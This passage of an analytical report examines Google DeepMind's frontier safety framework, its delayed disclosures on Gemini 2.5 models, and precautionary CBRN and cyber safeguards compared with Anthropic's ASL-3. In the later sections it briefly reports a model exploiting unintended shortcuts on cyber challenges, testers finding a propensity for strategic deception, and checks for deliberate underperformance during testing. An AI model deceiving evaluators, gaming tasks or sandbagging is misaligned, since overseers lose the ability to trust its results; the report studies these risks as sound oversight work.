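The third defence, one technical report per family, is reasonable for a document dozens of pages long, if shorter cards cover each important model in the meantime. Bankston feared that Google would stop publishing separate results for fine-tuned versions, which can behave very differently from the model they come from. The May card has separate results for the 6 May revision on ordinary content safety and cyber risk, which partly address this concern, but it has no new results for the framework's other risks.

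Google could have offered a better defence based on the wording of the commitments. None of the passages its critics quoted sets a deadline, so a company that reports late has arguably still kept its commitment. Requiring every report on release day could also push staff to rush the tests. Still, people who read a promise to report on a new model will naturally expect the report while the model is new, and a company that means something else can say so in advance. Google could meet the letter's demand for a timeline by setting a fixed delay and keeping to it.

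The alleged breach of commitment VIII is the clearest one, and the lack of a deadline does less to excuse it. In April, Google did not answer Fortune's direct questions about whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* calls this an explicit breach, but says Google violated only the spirit of commitment I. In late August, Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute and with outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. The institute had received it only after the March launch. Because commitment VIII includes the words "if at all", Google could have complied by saying in April that no government had tested the model before release. It gave that information only in August, five months after the launch.

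The outside testing described in *Gemini 2.5* focused on the 6 May version, so it too came after the March launch. Google's August statement that its models undergo checks "by UK AISI and other third-party testers" was accurate but left out this timing. Commitment I does not clearly forbid outside testing after launch, because companies agreed to consider outside results only "as appropriate".

### Disclosure under the framework

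The framework did not require Google DeepMind to publish the alert. In version 1.0, the company said it was "exploring" policies for alerting outside bodies when a model met evaluation thresholds. Had the company adopted such a policy, it would have covered a case like Gemini 2.5 Pro. From version 2.0 to version 3.1, the company has aimed to inform governments only when a model has reached a CCL and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. That excludes a model that reaches an alert threshold but not the CCL, as well as a model that reaches the CCL but has safeguards the company considers adequate.

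The disclosures about Gemini 2.5 Pro came from Google's general practice of publishing model cards and technical reports. Google DeepMind's frontier safety page now also directs readers to separate safety reports for full results and mitigation plans. This is more than the framework requires, but the company can change a practice more easily than a written commitment.

Delay matters most when a result is close to a threshold. If a model is far below every threshold, outsiders lose little by reading about it a month late. Gemini 2.5 Pro was close enough to the cyber CCL that the verdict depended on the company's judgement, which outside experts could not question until they had seen it. The delay also made the warning less useful, because it concerned models that might arrive within a few months, and more than one of those months had passed before the public could read it.

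Publication also lets readers spot possible mistakes. In the May card, Google corrected its average score on the AI research tasks of RE-Bench to 0.73, after recalculating it with the method of METR, the research group behind the benchmark. But the card still said the model performed at roughly 10 to 30 per cent of the level of human experts, which is hard to reconcile with the new figure. By June, Google had removed that sentence and softened its account of the safety buffer. In May it wrote that if a model raised no alert, "we can assume" that models developed before the next regular tests will not reach the CCL. In June it said only that they were unlikely to reach it.

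### Later models and the law

Google DeepMind published its safety documentation sooner for Deep Think. SecurityBrief quoted the company's plan to give the model to trusted testers first. The Google DeepMind model card is dated 1 August 2025, the day of the public launch, so readers could see that day that the company had not settled the CBRN question. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind published a separate report on the framework tests in November 2025, the month of the model's release, instead of leaving them for a technical report on the whole model family.

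California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, set the deadline that the voluntary commitments lacked. It requires large developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model. The report must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Giving others access to a model mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment under the act, so a company could again argue that a release is "experimental", but that exception would be hard to apply to a model open to hundreds of millions of free users.

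## Whether this differs from acting as a precaution

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which were stricter than those on any of its earlier models. Opus 4 had done clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on key tests of dangerous capabilities, so Anthropic could no longer rule out the need for ASL-3. Anthropic later said it was worried that the model might help people with a basic scientific education develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

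Google DeepMind faced nearly the same doubt when it released Deep Think that August, and it also called its approach precautionary.

| | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed ASL-3 | The model reached the CBRN alert threshold, and the company could not rule out the CCL |
| Safeguards on use | The ASL-3 standard, prepared in advance | Measures chosen for this model, with a safety case |
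| Security of the weights | Raised to ASL-3 | Already at the level recommended for the CCL |
| Who decided | Anthropic | Google DeepMind, through its Responsibility and Safety Council |
| Final verdict | No deadline | No deadline; the company announced one in November 2025 |

Anthropic's policy specified in advance how to respond to uncertainty. *Activating ASL3 protections* says that Anthropic must apply the higher standard to a model that reaches a capability threshold, and also to one that it has not yet determined to be "sufficiently far below" a threshold. The same announcement says that the policy "allows" Anthropic to err on the side of caution, so it is unclear whether the company felt obliged to act or free to. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework required only a response plan. The company chose a plan for Deep Think that resembled the treatment of a model at the CCL, but the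 framework would have allowed a less strict plan.

The largest practical difference was in security. ASL-3 includes more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. One control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights, which gives Anthropic more time to notice a theft. A one-terabyte file takes about 28 hours to leave at 10 megabytes a second, but more than eleven days at 1 megabyte a second. Google DeepMind took no comparable step in response to its doubt about Deep Think. In April 2026, it extended its own recommendation to cover well-resourced non-state groups.

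The two companies were closer in how they controlled use of the model. Anthropic added classifiers that check prompts and answers in real time and block a narrow class of CBRN content. The classifiers are meant to prevent extended help with a weapon, especially through jailbreaks that work on any question. Anthropic does not try to block single facts that are easy to find elsewhere. Google DeepMind also intervened on answers and monitored accounts.

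Neither company had to reach a final conclusion. Anthropic said it would keep testing Opus 4 and "may remove or adjust" the safeguards if the model proved to be below the threshold. By 2026 it was on the third version of its policy and reported that even a long laboratory trial had given ambiguous results, so a precaution that stays in place until the evidence is clear may last a long time.

OpenAI made a similar choice for an agent that can browse the web and run code. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the company lacked definitive evidence that the agent could give dangerous help with biology, but it treated the launch as "High capability" in biology and chemistry and activated the safeguards for that level.

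A developer acting as a precaution still needs good evidence. The research group Epoch AI asked how exactly Anthropic had reached its conclusion about Opus 4, and reviewed eight developers' biological risk tests. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models quickly reach the top of the public benchmarks, with uncertain implications for the real risk. If every new model does so, developers can say that they cannot rule out danger for any of them, and that statement no longer distinguishes one model from another.

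### The later verdict and the rule for doubtful cases

Google DeepMind settled the question about Deep Think in one sentence of its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, writing that further analysis had "confirmed that the CCL was not met." It did not describe the analysis or say when the analysis ended.

Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* proposes a useful standard for such documents: an outside reader should be able to follow the steps from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the mitigations and the remaining risk. For Deep Think, readers can follow the evidence that raised the doubt but not the evidence that removed it.

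It is also unclear which definition of the CCL the company used to clear the model. Seven weeks after Deep Think came out, version 3.0 replaced the test about help towards mass casualties with the one about expected harm at severe scale. Expected harm is the severity of an outcome weighted by its likelihood. The new definition also covers actors with more resources, so it is not simply a looser test.

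The new definition changes how much some kinds of help count. Saving an attacker a month matters only if it makes an attack more likely or worse, for instance because the attacker would otherwise have given up. In the tests of Gemini 3 Pro, the uplift was mostly saved time, and Google DeepMind judged that this would not add expected harm at severe scale.

The rule closest to Anthropic's policy is in the same report. Google DeepMind mitigates "accordingly" when it cannot rule out that a model has reached a CCL. For CBRN, it asks its experts whether they can rule out additional expected harm at severe scale, so the burden is on showing that the model is safe. The company also includes a safety margin to account for the limits of its tests and threat models, but does not give its size.

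If "accordingly" means the same treatment as for a model at the CCL, Google DeepMind would apply the full safeguards as a precaution to a model that may have reached the CCL. A model that reaches the alert but is clearly below the CCL would get a response plan. Google DeepMind had in effect taken this precaution for Deep Think, with a safety case and a review by its council, before it published the rule. But "accordingly" could also mean something milder, and Google DeepMind, unlike Anthropic, did not write the rule for these risks into its policy.

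### Gemini 3 Pro and its successors

Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the CBRN alert threshold. Its answers to open-ended questions were generally accurate but added little to what was already on the web and lacked the detail an attacker would need. In the red-teaming exercise, experts worked through attack scenarios stage by stage and compared the model's help with a summary of what the internet alone would provide. They found minimal uplift in all four CBRN fields. The nuclear answers were generally actionable but added little to what people could find online.

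These findings are hard to reconcile with those for Deep Think, where the experts had reported substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process. On the published biology benchmarks, Gemini 3 Pro did notably better than Deep Think on a set of questions about cloning, and the difference between their scores on a virology test was not statistically significant. Perhaps Deep Think's parallel reasoning helps more in a long exercise than in multiple-choice tests, or the experts may have used a different baseline or a stricter idea of uplift. Google DeepMind did not compare the two exercises, so Gemini 3 Pro's result does not show that the alarm over Deep Think was false.

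Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro could save time for technically trained users but gave people with less training little help and sometimes hindered them. This is reassuring about novices, but the CCL depends on an attacker's resources, and a trained attacker can have few resources.

Google DeepMind also considered early results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, coordinated and helped to fund. Novices attempted laboratory work relevant to a biological threat, some with AI models and others with only the internet. The trial is more direct evidence than any written test because it tests practical skill, which text alone may not convey. But the Gemini model in the trial was 2.5 Pro, and Google DeepMind gave no figures for the effect.

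In cybersecurity, Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold, as the two Gemini 2.5 models had. It solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges on the key skills benchmark, up from 6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It found an unintended shortcut on two of the 11, but experts counted both because they judged that it could probably have solved them properly.

The old benchmark had little room left to measure further progress, so Google DeepMind turned to 13 newer challenges that simulate whole attacks. The model must, for instance, find a weakness, break in, map the network and break in again. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the challenges, which the company took as confirmation that the model was below the CCL. This is good evidence that the model could not run such attacks alone, but weaker evidence about uplift. A model that completes every stage but one scores zero, the same as a model that fails at the start,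 and a human attacker might supply the missing stage.

Google DeepMind's cost estimates could help close this gap. Its researchers studied more than ten of the highest-impact attacks of the previous 15 years and asked experts what each phase had cost and how much of it AI might automate. If one phase accounts for 60 per cent of an attack's cost and AI cannot help with it, automating everything else saves at most 40 per cent. The company used such estimates to interpret its test results but did not publish the estimates.

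The results for the other risks raised no alert. In a study with 610 participants, Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour more than printed arguments did on most measures, but not significantly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its score on AI research tasks was still well below the alert threshold. Outside testers found a "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in limited circumstances. Google DeepMind thought severe harm was very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth or at working out its own situation.

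Three months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at cyber tasks than Gemini 3 Pro and again reached the alert threshold but not the CCL. Google DeepMind continued its cyber mitigations, according to a passage of its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) that the website ConductAtlas reproduces.

Google also restricted who could use Gemini 4 Argon. On 30 September 2026, it announced that it would withhold Argon, its most powerful model at the time, from the public for now, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Kovacs's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (2026) reports that vetted cyber defenders received it first, without the usual guardrails, through Google's Fairwind Program. This approach suits cyber risk because attackers and defenders can both use the skill of finding weaknesses. Google said Argon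 had already found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide.

Version 3.1 of the framework allows such staged releases. Google DeepMind considers small, private deployments potentially much less risky than public ones. A footnote lets the company skip the full capability assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the governance function accepts the remaining risk.

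Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses CBRN risk against both the CCL and the lower TCL. It also considers whether the model recognised that it was being tested and deliberately underperformed, which could keep a capable model from triggering an alert. Separate chapters cover outside testing and how well the safeguards against cyber, chemical and biological misuse resist jailbreaks. The company found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although some components of the work "are getting automated" with humans still involved. This finding is more direct than the one for Gemini 3 Pro, which the company inferred from that model's result on the automation tests.

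Argon was Google's strongest model for only four weeks. On 28 October, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced a successor, Carbon, with "state-of-the-art cybersecurity" capabilities. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index still had no entry for Carbon after an update on 5 November.

### The argument for alerts

The argument for an alert system depends on three assumptions: that the alert comes early enough, that the company can prepare mitigations before a model reaches the CCL, and that judging each case individually spares users restrictions that turn out to be unnecessary. If all three hold, a developer gains little by activating full safeguards as soon as there is doubt.

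The cyber findings support the assumption about timing. Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold by spring 2025, and Google DeepMind still placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below the CCL in February 2026. The company therefore had most of a year to prepare, although it changed the definition of the CCL and the main test during that time.

For CBRN, the alert came too late to be useful as a warning. If the later assessment is right, Deep Think was below the CCL all along, so the alert came before the model reached that level. But Google DeepMind could not tell this when it had to decide whether to release the model. A safety buffer has to allow for measurement error as well as progress between tests.

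The invented model line from the first section reaches the CCL at 12 units of effective compute. If the company tests at every sixfold increase and the tests are exact, an alert at 2 units is low enough. But if a model's true capability may correspond to twice the compute that the tests indicate, a model that tests just below 2 units could really be near 4, and a sixfold increase would take it to about 24, far past the CCL. To allow for this error, the company would have to set the alert at 1 unit.

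Rapid releases can also shorten the time the buffer provides. The plan in Version 1.0 was to test after every three months of fine-tuning progress, but Google replaced Argon with a stronger model in four weeks. Testing before each major release would still detect the change in capability, but an alert for one model may leave only weeks to prepare for the next.

Whether mitigations can be ready in time depends on the kind of mitigation. Google DeepMind had safeguards on Deep Think's answers in place at launch, which counts in its favour. A company can also tighten monitoring or block more answers after a release, but tightening security after model weights are stolen is too late, because nobody can recall them. Anthropic began preparing for ASL-3 before it had a model that might need it, and it said that activating the standard early let it refine the protections before they became necessary.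 Google DeepMind's framework also provides for mitigations before a model reaches a CCL "where appropriate", but it lets the company choose specific measures after the model has reached it.

The strongest argument for case-by-case judgement is that precaution has drawbacks. Anthropic acknowledges that its classifiers may occasionally block legitimate questions and that they moderately increase the computing needed to run the model. Deep Think's later clearance also suggests that a developer who treats every doubtful model as dangerous will sometimes be wrong.

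Still, Google DeepMind's judgement spared users few restrictions, because the company kept CBRN mitigations on Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution even though that model had not reached the alert threshold. This also answers part of the criticism of its brief verdict on Deep Think, since the company did not use that verdict to drop the safeguards from the next model. But if the safeguards stay whatever the analysis finds, the argument that analysis avoids needless restrictions is much weaker.

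A simple calculation shows where the two approaches disagree. Let *p* be the chance that a model has reached the CCL, *H* the harm that safeguards would prevent if it has, and *B* the burden they place on legitimate users. The safeguards are worth applying when *p* × *H* is greater than *B*. If *H* is a hundred times *B*, any chance above 1 per cent is enough, and further study can change the decision only if it lowers the estimated chance below that. For narrow CBRN classifiers, *B* is probably small, which favours precaution. It may be large for expensive security measures or a block on all cyber questions, which makes Google DeepMind's preference for studying the model first easier to defend in those cases.

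The company can also defend its new definition on these grounds. A threshold based on expected harm is closer to *p* × *H* than one based on scientific knowledge, and it makes sense to ask whether a model's help would change what happens in the world. But because estimates of expected harm are so uncertain, the new definition leaves more to the company's judgement.

The lack of a deadline is harder to defend. Deep Think was available for at least three months before the company published its verdict, and no version of the framework would have required it to publish one. The safeguards limited the risk in the meantime. But if a CCL calls for better security than the company already has, the weights could be under-protected while the company studies whether the model has reached it. Google DeepMind could prevent this by adding its "cannot rule out" rule to the framework and applying the recommended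 security until it has shown that the model is below the CCL.
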